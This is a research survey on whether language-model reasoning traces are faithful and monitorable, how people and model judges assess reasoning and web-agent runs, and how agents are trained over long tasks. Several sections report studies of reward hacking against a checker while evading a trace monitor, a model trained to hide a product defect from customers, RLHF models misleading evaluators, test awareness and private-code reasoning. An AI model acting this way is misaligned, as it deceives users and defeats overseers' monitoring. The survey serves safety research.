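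Before training, Llama 3.1 8B answered long sums by listing the numbers and writing down a wrong total. After training, it added them one at a time, as in "calculate 6 + 89 = 95", and its accuracy rose from 1% to 98%. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 19.6% to 57.1%, compared with 63.3% for a similar method that left the question visible. The Markovian version, which hid the question, scored about 13 points lower than that method on the general-knowledge test MMLU but slightly higher on the science questions of ARC-Challenge.

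Hiding the question when the model answers changes which sentences in its reasoning are useful. FRIT deleted the sentence about Bob's two apples because the model could read the number in the question, whereas a Markovian model has to copy that number into the trace. A Markovian shopping agent would have to write down the user's budget and every price it might need, which would suit Ought's proposal to give each part of a task to a separate model call.

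Viteri and colleagues found that damaging the traces lowered the probability of the correct answer more than it did with ordinary training. They also gave Llama's traces to other models. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could use them, so the traces are unlikely to be in a private code.

Viteri and colleagues describe their goal as informativeness, a weaker property than full faithfulness. The answer has to depend on the trace, because the model sees nothing else when it answers, but the trace may not give the reason for the choice. Suppose an agent settles on shop A's sponsored listing while it reads the page, then writes a five-shop comparison that favours shop A. With the page hidden, the comparison does cause the purchase, but the agent wrote it to fit a choice it had already made. Viteri and colleagues argue that a model can't solve a hard problem just by reading the question, so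 it will use the trace to work out the answer. That is convincing for long sums, but an agent can pick the first listing without working anything out.

### Rewarding information about the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward the mutual information between a trace and the output that follows it, without using a second reader. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose that, over many attempts at the same prompt, an agent buys from shop A half the time and from shop B half the time. Without the trace, there is one bit of uncertainty about the purchase. If the trace always reveals the shop, the mutual information is one bit. If the agent writes the same trace every time, it is zero. If the trace points to each shop equally often and the agent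 buys from that shop 80% of the time, 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits.

For a prompt $x$, GRPO already samples a group of $K$ attempts, each with a trace $z_k$ and an output $o_k$. The estimate for attempt $i$ is

$$\hat{I}_i = \ln \pi(o_i \mid z_i, x) - \ln \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi(o_i \mid z_k, x)$$

The first term measures how probable the output was after its own trace, and the second measures how probable it would have been after the group's traces on average. If a purchase had a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.5 on average, the estimate is $\ln(0.9/0.5)$, or about 0.59. Anwar and colleagues used groups of 16, divided the estimate by the output's length and capped the resulting reward.

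Connecting this quantity with faithfulness makes sense because a language model computes its internal states from the prompt and the text so far. For a fixed prompt, the trace and the output can therefore vary together only if the wording of the trace affects the output. But that effect may come from just a few words. If a trace opens with "shop A looks good" and continues with an invented comparison, the opening alone might determine the purchase. Anwar and colleagues point out that a trace can also score well by repeating parts of the output or by justifying an answer after the fact.

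A low score is also ambiguous. An agent that compares prices carefully and buys the cheapest laptop on every attempt scores zero, because its traces all lead to the same purchase. The two earlier shopping models, one that uses its comparison and one that ignores it, would both score zero in shops where the first listing is always the cheapest.

Anwar and colleagues tested the reward on tasks with a loophole. In one, a checker for hard mathematics problems also accepted any negative number. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to pass the checker without being flagged by a monitor, a second model that read its traces for signs of cheating. In a problem about melting snowballs, the trace derived 1/2, but the model answered −50, and the monitor did not flag it. A model trained with the extra reward for mutual information also derived 1/2 and gave that as its answer. The correct answer was 1/5, so the model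 was wrong, but its answer matched its reasoning. With the extra reward, cheating never became common on the mathematics problems and eventually stopped on a programming task. On a third task, translating mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, it became less common but did not stop.

In the comparison runs, traces on the mathematics and Lean tasks became misleading even when the model was rewarded only for passing the checker. Leaving the trace out of the reward was therefore not enough to keep it informative.

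The reward can also change what a model does. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues started with a customer-service model that other researchers had trained to hide a product defect and to keep the concealment out of its trace. The model explicitly denied the defect in 75.7% of test cases. Anwar and colleagues trained it further with a reward for mutual information and a penalty for changing its answers too much, but with no reward for honesty. It then disclosed the defect every time. A trace and an output can agree because the model admits its lie in the trace or because it stops lying, and this model stopped lying. That is good for customers, but it would have taught a developer little about why the original model lied, because the training had replaced its behaviour.

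The outcome also depended on the strength of the penalty. Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on realistic prompts and on prompts with signs that they were tests, such as fake web domains. Before training, 11.8% of the model's traces included a mention that it might be in a test. The share rose to 28.1% with a strong penalty and fell to 7.2% with a weak one.

Because the reward uses the model's own probabilities, reasoning in a private code can earn as much reward as reasoning in plain English. Anwar and colleagues found anecdotal signs that models may develop such codes, and suggested computing the reward with another model's probabilities instead. REMUL's listeners provide a similar safeguard, since a code that only the speaker understands wouldn't help them.

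### Changing how the model learns from a reward

When an answer earns a reward, ordinary GRPO strengthens whatever produced it, including any direct route from the prompt to the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes four ways to weaken that route without changing the reward. All four leave the model's attempts as they were and alter only the update that follows:

- The update mask blocks the answer's access to the prompt while the program recomputes the probabilities for the update.
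- The gradient mask keeps that access but blocks the training signal that would strengthen it.
- CoT Gradient lets only the positions in the trace contribute directly to changes in the weights.
- FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt during the update and trains the model to cope with the disturbance.

Unlike a Markovian model, the trained model can still read the prompt when it answers.

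One experiment gave a small Gemma model arithmetic problems that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses and seldom mentioned them. All four methods made mentions much more common. The researchers then changed the guess in either the prompt or the trace. As ordinary training went on, the answer depended more on the version in the prompt. With both masks and CoT Gradient, the version in the trace mattered about as much or more. This test is better evidence than the mentions, because a trace can contain the professor's number without naming the professor as its source.

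A second experiment rewarded a larger Gemma model for repairing code so that it passed a few visible tests. Under every method, the model learned to write lookup tables that returned the expected results. The table almost never appeared in the trace with ordinary training or the gradient mask, but it often did with the other three methods, where a monitor reading the trace could have found it.

The final experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints and added wrong hints only at test time. Models trained with CoT Gradient followed the hints about as often as ordinarily trained models. When they followed a hint, it appeared at least implicitly in about 90% of their traces, whereas under ordinary training this share fell as training continued. CoT Gradient did not reduce accuracy on problems without hints, so it looks the most practical of the four.

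### From usable to faithful

The matching reward has the same limit as any judge that reads only text. If the first listing is the cheapest, the two shopping models write the same comparison, and REMUL's listeners can give both all nine points. The link between usable and faithful traces is therefore a hypothesis about how models tend to write, and REMUL's test scores support it only modestly.

Listeners can also agree with a speaker for reasons unrelated to its argument. A trace might give the answer away early, by opening with "probably shop A" and only then comparing the shops. REMUL's speakers don't seem to have relied on this, because early giveaways should lower the early-answering score, and Qwen3's score rose on three of the four question sets. Sivakumaran and colleagues describe that score as based on accuracy, so a model could raise it just by making more mistakes, but REMUL's accuracy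 rose as well. Deleting any sentence that names the answer, then showing listeners the rest of the trace, would be a more direct check.

A shared bias is harder to rule out. If the speaker and all the listeners favour the first listing, they will agree whatever the trace contains. Using different models as listeners may help. When Sivakumaran and colleagues replaced the three models with three copies of Qwen3, the gain in hint acknowledgement shrank from 2.6 points to 0.6 on one set of questions and from 2.8 to 0.7 on another. Those differences are within the noise, though, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they can still share biases.

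Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, control for both problems. Their second model, the simulator, reads the question, the trace and the answer, and then has to predict what the first model will answer to a changed question. Another simulator makes the same prediction without the trace. Let $F_{\text{trace}}$ and $F_{\text{answer}}$ be 1 if the respective prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The trace's contribution is

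$$F_{\text{trace}} - F_{\text{answer}}$$

A value of 1 means the trace was needed for the right prediction, and −1 means it misled the simulator. A trace gets no credit for merely revealing the original answer, because both simulators already have it. Of the more general changed questions, which a language model writes, Hase and Potts keep only those that the simulator itself answers differently from the first model, so a bias the two models share can't produce the right prediction.

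Unlike REMUL, this setup runs the model again on the changed question, so it can also distinguish the two shopping models. If the change puts an overpriced laptop in the first slot, a simulator that relies on the comparison in the trace will wrongly predict the purchase made by the model that ignores that comparison. The error counts against that model's trace.

Hase and Potts trained GPT-OSS-120B this way on logic questions. When the changed question removed a planted cue, such as a professor's opinion, a monitor's score for detecting the cue's influence, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose by 35 points. When the questions were changed in more general ways, the simulator's accuracy rose by only 2 points. Teaching a model to name a planted influence is evidently much easier than teaching it to write reasoning that predicts its behaviour more broadly. Even the skill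 of naming influences didn't carry over from cues in favour of an answer to cues against one.

The way Hase and Potts make training examples partly explains the size of the first gain. When a trace fails the test, the model rewrites it to state that the cue influenced the answer, and the rewritten trace becomes a preferred example if the simulator then predicts correctly. This method was five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone. The admission accurately describes the model's behaviour, but the model added it after the fact, so passing the test doesn't establish that the rest of the trace produced the answer.

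A trace can become more useful to a reader while the model that produced it attends less to it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studied models trained with automatic checks of their answers. Traces that were easier to monitor tended to come from models whose answers attended more to the prompt and often less to the trace. Attention is only a rough guide to influence, but this finding is still a reason for anyone who rewards usable traces to also edit some of them and check whether the model's own answer changes.

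All of this would take more compute on long agent tasks. REMUL already needs nine continuations for every attempt on a short puzzle. A listener that took over a shopping task a quarter of the way through would have to open pages and compare prices itself, and every listener would need an identical copy of the shop.

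## How well people and models judge reasoning steps

When it is impractical to rerun an agent or pass its trace to several listeners, developers usually ask a person or model to rate the trace. The rating's usefulness depends on how well that judge can assess reasoning. Researchers first measured this ability in mathematics, where a competent reader can check each step.

### Step labels in mathematics

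*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback using a 70-billion-parameter model and the school math problems in GSM8K. Labellers saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning that its content was wrong or that the model would have to undo it to reach the right answer. All steps before that one counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect.

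The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one. Training on human-written solutions counts as process feedback here, because the model learns to imitate every step. The last column covers only problems the model answered correctly.

| Model trained on | Solution picked by | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
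| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Outcome feedback produced almost as many right answers and needed only the final number for each problem, but it left more errors in the reasoning. One solution reached the right number of face masks while claiming that "there are 2 days in a day".

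The outcome reward model judged steps fairly well, even though it had learned only from whether final answers were right or wrong. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for labels based on the final answer, the kind it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect this is because recognising a bad step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that the result may not hold in other domains, where wrong steps lead to good results more often than in mathematics. For example, a shopping agent that skips four of five shops may still buy the cheapest laptop.

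The labellers often disagreed, even though they had a reference solution. In the second row of the table, both labellers found a wrong step in 4.8% of the solutions, and at least one did in 18.0%. The 11.4% is the average of these two figures. These labels are too noisy to rank the best systems. The study's best system had a trace error of 3.4%, but the two labellers never both found a mistake in the same solution.

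In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 step labels for solutions to harder competition problems. Labellers gave +1 to a correct step that advanced the solution, 0 to a neutral step and −1 to an incorrect one. On these problems, process feedback also led to more correct final answers than outcome feedback. A reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78% of the test problems, compared with 72% for one trained on outcomes.

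Later work often replaced human labellers with an automatic estimate. A program has the model continue the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Pan and colleagues trace this kind of estimate to process reward models for mathematics and note that it has since spread to systems that look up documents. It is much cheaper than human labelling, but it measures how often the model succeeds from a step rather than whether the step is correct. A wrong step gets a high score if the model usually recovers from it, and a correct step gets a low one if the model can't complete the solution.

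Both kinds of label measure correctness, not faithfulness. Like the rewards for supported steps in the two FaithRL methods, they can favour a sound derivation that the model never used over a faithful account of mistaken reasoning. Uesato and colleagues say that written steps need not represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in its activations.

### Evaluators after RLHF

Judging solutions to school problems is easy for labellers who have a reference solution. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people harder material in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and measured how well they judged a model's outputs before and after the model was trained with RLHF.

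Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to pick the correct answer from two options for a question about a long passage. They could consult the passage, and they saw the model's choice with an argument for it. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Neither group knew which version of the model had written an output.

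For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models. One was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, and the other on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, roughly how the evaluators checked code. The last column of the table covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

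| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The model's accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. Random guessing on the reading questions would be wrong half the time, so the evaluators in the second row ended up doing worse than chance. This looks like what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, with real people as the judges, although nobody had asked the model to mislead anyone.

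The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF than on earlier ones, so they were making an effort. But a passage of about 5,000 tokens would take perhaps 15 minutes to read properly, so they had to rely on the model's argument. They would presumably have done better with more time, but people who label preferences for training also have limited time, and the reward model learns from whatever they decide.

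Wen and colleagues also trained a version using true correctness as the reward. Its accuracy improved, and its wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

Both models had only 7 billion parameters, and the arguments came after the answers, so the arguments were explanations rather than traces in the strict sense. The evaluators judged only whether an output was right, which doesn't show whether they could have told how the model reached it.

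### Guessing which sentences mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested that more directly. They asked 80 native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree the same 50 questions about traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for GSM8K problems. Each question showed a trace up to a target sentence, and participants had to pick the one sentence, out of four earlier ones, that had influenced the target.

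Levy and colleagues determined the right answers with an intervention test. They deleted one earlier sentence, kept all the others and had the model write the target sentence again, with no randomness in its output. If the new sentence meant something different, the target depended on the deleted one. Participants also got the beginning of the new sentence as a hint.

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option restates the problem, including the length of each sprint. Another is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The "Hmm" sentence is the right answer, though most people would probably choose the restatement. The model can still read the sprint length in the question if the restatement is missing, but without the "Hmm" sentence it moves on to what it should find first.

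Participants averaged 29% correct, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and the best reached 48%. Scores had no clear link with education, a science background, use of AI tools or time spent on a question. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only about 40% of the time. Participants scored 37.8% on R1's traces but only 20.9% on Qwen3's, which is below chance.

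This test is harsh and measures something narrower than whether people understand a solution. Deleting a sentence has no effect if the same fact appears elsewhere. The sentence directly before the target was excluded from the options because a model that loses it writes it again. A change in what the model writes next also may not change its final answer. In the sprint question, someone who picks the restatement has correctly identified what the arithmetic requires, even though they are wrong about the effect of deleting it.

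Still, a judge who credits individual steps for a success is making much the same guess. *Deliberative Credit Assignment* relies on such guesses whenever its reviewers agree. Levy's participants agreed often and were mostly wrong when they did. Practice might help, but even a perfect reader couldn't tell from reading the trace whether the answer depends on it. As *Faithfulness as Information Flow* notes, only changing the trace can reveal that.

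### Model judges of written reasoning

A model can read far more traces than a person can. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested three models as judges on 450 solutions from PRM800K in which human labellers had approved every step. A language model rewrote one step in each solution so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed from what came before, so the location of the error was known.

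In one version of the task, the judge saw the solution up to and including the step being judged, and decided whether that step followed from the earlier ones. In the other, the judge read the whole solution and looked for the faulty step, if there was one. The false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered steps or solutions in which the judge reported an error.

| Judge | One step: caught | One step: false alarms | Whole solution: noticed an error | Whole solution: false alarms | Named the right step |
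|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

Despite the high detection rates, false alarms could make most flags wrong. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions contain a bad step. Reading whole solutions, o4-mini would correctly flag about 19 of every 100 and wrongly flag another 32, so only 37% of its flags would be right. A developer who trained on those flags would mostly penalize good solutions.

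Mittal and Arike also deleted steps and asked the judges to rate the completeness of the remaining reasoning from 0 to 4. At the highest level of deletion, a 13-step solution lost six steps. The judges still gave average scores of 2.9 to 3.3, against a reference of 2.17. GPT-4.1 produced the reference scores with the deleted steps in view, so they aren't independent of the judges, but the gap is large and all three judges overrated completeness. Training an agent on scores this lenient gives it little incentive to write down everything it relied on.

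Despite the benchmark's name, its ground-truth labels record whether a step follows and whether steps are missing. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out to label faithfulness itself. Two experts read more than 1,000 traces from four models on logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions, and labelled each as faithful or unfaithful. They looked for signs such as skipped steps and explanations that favoured one answer from the start. They discussed their disagreements and dropped the cases they couldn't settle.

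About a third of the traces were unfaithful by these labels, including 185 that ended in a correct answer. Another 189 were faithful but ended in a wrong answer. Shen and colleagues then compared eleven automatic methods by F1 score, which balances the share of unfaithful traces a method finds against the share of traces it flags that are actually unfaithful. A model judge that assessed the whole trace for faithfulness averaged 62 out of 100 across the sixteen combinations of model and question set, compared with 45 for planting mistakes, 41 for early answering and 32 for random guessing.

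The benchmark measures how closely a judge agrees with two experts who decided by careful reading, so a judge that reads for the same signs has a built-in advantage. Its scores therefore don't show that reading detects unfaithfulness better than intervening does. An agent that writes an accurate five-shop comparison and then ignores it would probably count as faithful here, and an intervention test that caught it would lose points. Shen and colleagues leave it to future work to find out whether the signs match what happens inside the model.

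The whole-trace judge's average F1 was much lower on Gemini 2.5 Flash (47) than on Llama 3.1 8B (74). Shen and colleagues take this as evidence that stronger models write more deceptively plausible traces. That may be so, but Gemini also had fewer unfaithful traces, which lowers F1 even for random guessing, from 40 on Llama to 23 on Gemini.

### Model judges of web agents

Someone judging a web agent also has to follow pages, clicks and forms. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs by four models on websites, including shops, forums and office software. Six researchers specialising in web agents recorded whether each run succeeded, whether it caused side effects and whether the agent got stuck repeating actions. Their labels served as the ground truth. Annotators agreed about success on 89.3% of the runs that two of them labelled.

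None of the twelve model judges reached a precision of 70%, so more than three in ten of the runs each one passed were failures according to the experts. GPT-4o came closest at 69.8%, and it recognised 83.1% of the real successes. The websites' automatic checks had a precision of 83.8% but recognised only 55.9% of the successes. One check rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because it accepted only the name by itself.

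Preference training depends on comparisons, and errors in judging can reverse the ranking of two agents. On the WebArena websites, the experts gave the GPT-4o agent a success rate of 42.3% and an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%. The GPT-4o judge gave the GPT-4o agent 50.0% and the Qwen agent 52.6%, and the automatic checks also ranked the Qwen agent higher.

Side effects were even harder to judge. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini reported one, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time. Such warnings are of little use to someone who wants an agent to buy one laptop and nothing else. Lù and colleagues also found that persuasive traces can sway models that judge agents.

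Most of these judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and today's models would very likely score higher. But today's agents would very likely score higher too, and a better agent's remaining failures are probably harder to spot.

### Remedies

One remedy is to show the human judge a model's criticism of the output. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise code, and reviewers preferred these critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. The models also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a model caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

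In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 on reading questions like those Wen and colleagues used. People who couldn't read the full passage chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one.

These are substantial gains, but they may not carry over to a model that has already learned what its judges miss. Wen and colleagues point out that most work on assisted judging hasn't tested it on misleading errors. A critic that learns from human approval could also learn to exploit what people miss, which is the problem it is supposed to fix. Both experiments were about correct answers, not faithful reasoning.

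In Mittal and Arike's results, narrowing the question from a whole solution to a single step also reduced false alarms, from 40–55% to 10–30%. This works well if something else has already picked out the suspicious step. If the judge has to check all 13 steps of a solution, a false-alarm rate of 10.4% per step gives a 76% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming that the errors are independent. A run of 300 steps would produce about 31 false alarms. Asking several judges and accepting any alarm would catch nearly all of the planted errors, but it would also raise more false alarms.

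The judge's instructions also matter. Shen and colleagues compared a judge that looked for errors in individual steps with the one that assessed the whole trace for faithfulness. The step-level judge averaged 55 and the whole-trace judge 62, partly because the step-level judge penalized honest mistakes. Seven points is a useful gain from changing the instructions, although the experts' reading still defines the correct answer.

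*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) derives the rubric from data instead. The method starts with runs that an automatic check has already scored, for example by comparing the final state of a shop's database with the correct one, and looks for criteria that predict the score from the trajectory alone. A judge can then use these criteria to grade new runs when repeating the check would be too expensive or unsafe. However, the criteria predict whether a run succeeds rather than whether its reasoning is faithful.

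The most drastic remedy is to hide the trace and show the judge only actions and tool results, so that the trace can't lead it to pass a failed run. There is little evidence on whether judges do better this way. Lù and colleagues tried the opposite, hiding the web pages from the GPT-4o mini judge so that it had to rely on the agent's reasoning and actions. Its precision was 60.7%. Adding a screenshot of the final page raised that only to 64.5%, so this judge made little use of the independent evidence in the screenshot.

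NNetNav, a judge that rates summaries of how the pages changed, had a precision of 52.5%. A judge built on the same Llama model that read the agent's reasoning, its actions and the final page had 67.7%. The two judges differ in other ways, including how they turn a rating into a verdict, so this doesn't prove that seeing the agent's trace helps. It does suggest that removing the trace won't make a judge reliable if its replacement leaves out details.

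Hiding the trace has a more predictable effect on training. Judges who see only the purchase can't favour a tidy trace over a faithful one, which removes one source of pressure towards misleading traces. Other sources can remain, since Anwar and colleagues saw traces become misleading under a reward computed without them. Hiding the trace also means that the judges' labels can no longer make the traces more faithful.

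## Trajectory and step feedback for long tasks

Credit assignment gets harder as tasks get longer, even with a judge who always knows whether the agent succeeded.

Suppose an agent needs 40 steps to research and buy a laptop. It gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others, and can't recover from a mistake. Its success rate is $0.98^{40}$, or about 45%. Halving the error rate, so that it gets each step right 99% of the time, raises the success rate by 22 percentage points to about 67%, but this requires someone to find the mistakes.

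One comparison between two whole attempts gives at most one bit of information about all 40 steps. A failed attempt contains about 1.4 mistakes on average, so 38 or 39 of its steps were correct, and training on the comparison makes those steps less likely too. Good steps also appear in successful attempts, so these errors partly cancel over many comparisons, but the remaining signal is weak. Getting the first step right raises the chance of success only from 44.6% to 45.5%, and the mistake that would lower it to zero happens in only one attempt in 50.

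Real agents can often go back after a wrong click. This makes a single mistake less harmful, but it also makes it harder to trace a failure to any one step.

### Comparing whole trajectories

The simplest method leaves the problem unsolved and relies on averaging. In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to whole trajectories, a method they called exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO). They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to imitate expert trajectories. The agent then attempted every training task once, and the environment scored each attempt. A program paired each attempt with the expert's trajectory for the same task, labeled the higher-scoring one as preferred, and dropped the pair if the scores were equal. After a round of DPO on these pairs, the updated agent attempted the tasks again.

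A trajectory's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the loss contains one sum for the winner and one for the loser:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w \mid h_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^w \mid h_t^w)} - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid h_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid h_t^l)}\right)$$

Here $h_t$ is the agent's full input at step $t$, and $a_t$ is its output, which includes its trace and its action. Every step has the same weight, and a trace receives the same credit or blame as the action that follows it.

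Song and colleagues tested ETO on WebShop and two text-based simulations, ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and ALFWorld (household chores). They compared it with imitation alone and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a second network to predict future reward. The scores are average rewards out of 100.

| Environment | Average length of expert runs | Imitation | PPO | ETO |
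|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 4.9 turns | 63.1 | 64.2 | 67.4 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 14.4 turns | 67.4 | 59.4 | 73.8 |
| ScienceWorld, new variations | not given | 53.0 | 51.7 | 65.0 |
| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 10.1 turns | 60.0 | 22.1 | 68.6 |
| ALFWorld, new variations | not given | 67.2 | 29.1 | 72.4 |

ETO beat imitation in every test. PPO scored poorly, but probably because of the model and training setup of the time. In a 2026 study, PPO alone solved 91% of ALFWorld tasks with a newer model of similar size.

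ETO depends heavily on its expert trajectories. When Song and colleagues skipped the imitation stage on WebShop, ETO reduced the untrained model's score from 17.9 to 12.5. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts raised the score to 48.4, and ETO then raised it to 51.2. Performance began to decline after two rounds of exploration on WebShop and ScienceWorld and after one on ALFWorld. Song and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting on a fixed set of expert runs.

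Applying DPO to whole trajectories also has a theoretical weakness. The closed form behind DPO treats a trajectory as a single output that the policy can choose freely. But an agent chooses only its own words and actions, not its observations, such as whether a shop has a laptop in stock. If observations are partly random, the loss can credit the agent for good luck.

*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) tries to fix this with a method called DMPO. It measures drift from the starting model by how often each policy reaches a given situation and takes a given action in it. It also corrects for the fact that a longer trajectory adds more terms to the sum. The resulting loss looks like ETO's, except that step $t$ of a $T$-step trajectory has the weight

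$$\alpha_t = \frac{\gamma^{t-1}\left(1-\gamma^{T-t+1}\right)}{1-\gamma^{T}}$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. With 40 steps and $\gamma = 0.9$, the first step has a weight of 1, the twentieth about 0.12 and the last about 0.002. Even as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the weight falls in a straight line to 1/40 at the last step. DMPO therefore assigns more of the credit to early steps, whether or not they mattered more. This suits an agent that goes wrong by searching for the wrong product, but not one that finds the right laptop and then picks the wrong delivery address.

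*SDPO* (2025), which trains agents for social conversation, argues that DMPO misapplies the Bradley-Terry model and never justifies its length correction. It also notes that ETO lacks a rigorous proof. Such methods are still used despite these objections. For example, *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) uses DMPO to train agents that work in a command-line terminal, and a program generates both the tasks and the checks that rank the trajectories.

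At about the same time, in 2024, Lior Shani and colleagues at Google published a version of RLHF in which the judge compares two complete conversations instead of two replies. In their main test, a simulated teacher explained a topic to a student, a setting where a reply that looks unhelpful by itself may help the student several turns later.

### Comparing steps from a shared starting point

If two trajectories are identical up to step 20 and differ afterwards, the first 19 steps can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. Iterative step-level process refinement (IPR), the method in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (2024), creates such pairs deliberately. The agent follows an expert trajectory up to some point and then takes its own next action. To compare that action with the expert's, a program uses repeated completions, like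 those behind the automatic step labels in mathematics. If the agent's action was worse, the two continuations become a preference pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(e^w_{t:n} \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e^w_{t:n} \mid h_t)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(e^l_{t:m} \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e^l_{t:m} \mid h_t)}\right)$$

Both continuations, $e^w$ and $e^l$, start from the same history $h_t$, so this loss neither rewards nor penalizes the steps they share. IPR adds it to an ETO-style loss over whole trajectories and an imitation loss.

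One completion isn't enough to judge a step. In the 40-step example, an agent that gets the first step right still fails 55% of the time, so a single completion would label a good first step as bad more often than not. With five completions, the chance that all of them fail after a good first step is about 5%. But running five completions from each of 40 steps takes about as much computation as a hundred full attempts.

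Song and colleagues also trained on step pairs, judging each step by the final reward. With the same training settings, the WebShop score fell from 67.4 to 8.3. Gentler settings brought it back to 62.8, slightly below imitation alone, and a mixture of step and trajectory pairs reached 64.3. The researchers suspect that inaccurate step labels hurt performance. Finer feedback therefore isn't automatically better, and one weak label for a whole trajectory may be more useful than 40 unreliable step labels.

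At each point in an expert trajectory, *Agentic-DPO* (2026) samples one action from the agent and trains the agent to prefer the expert's action. It doesn't need the completions or a reward model, and it doesn't run the environment. But it assumes that the expert's action is better. If the expert opened shop B's page next and the agent would have opened shop C's, the order may not matter, but training will still treat shop C as a mistake unless a filter removes that pair.

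### Training a model to score each step

A process reward model learns to predict what the repeated completions would have shown, so that developers don't have to run them for every new trajectory. AgentPRM, a 2025 method, scores an agent's step by its promise and its progress. Promise is roughly the chance that the task will succeed from this point. Let $q_t$ be that chance after step $t$. In its simplest form, progress is the change

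$$d_t = q_t - q_{t-1}$$

In the 40-step example, $q$ starts at 0.446 and rises with each correct step, by 0.009 at the first step and 0.02 at the last. If the agent makes a mistake at step 21, $q$ falls from 0.67 to zero, so that step scores −0.67. The 20 correct steps before it keep their small positive scores. The scores in a run add up to the final outcome minus the initial 0.446, so a perfect estimate of $q$ would solve the credit-assignment problem without changing what the agent is rewarded for overall.

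Real estimates are imperfect, and their benefit is harder to see. *ATTNSR* (2026) reports that its own adaptation of AgentPRM succeeded on 91.97% of 274 ALFWorld tasks and ordinary PPO on 91.24%, a difference of two tasks with one training run per method. A method that uses a language model to judge each turn reached 96.72%. Because the comparison used an adaptation of AgentPRM, it isn't strong evidence against the original.

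SWEET-RL, also from 2025, trains an evaluator that receives information the agent doesn't have. Giving a shopping agent's judge the page log is the same remedy, but SWEET-RL's evaluator uses the extra information to identify which turns helped.

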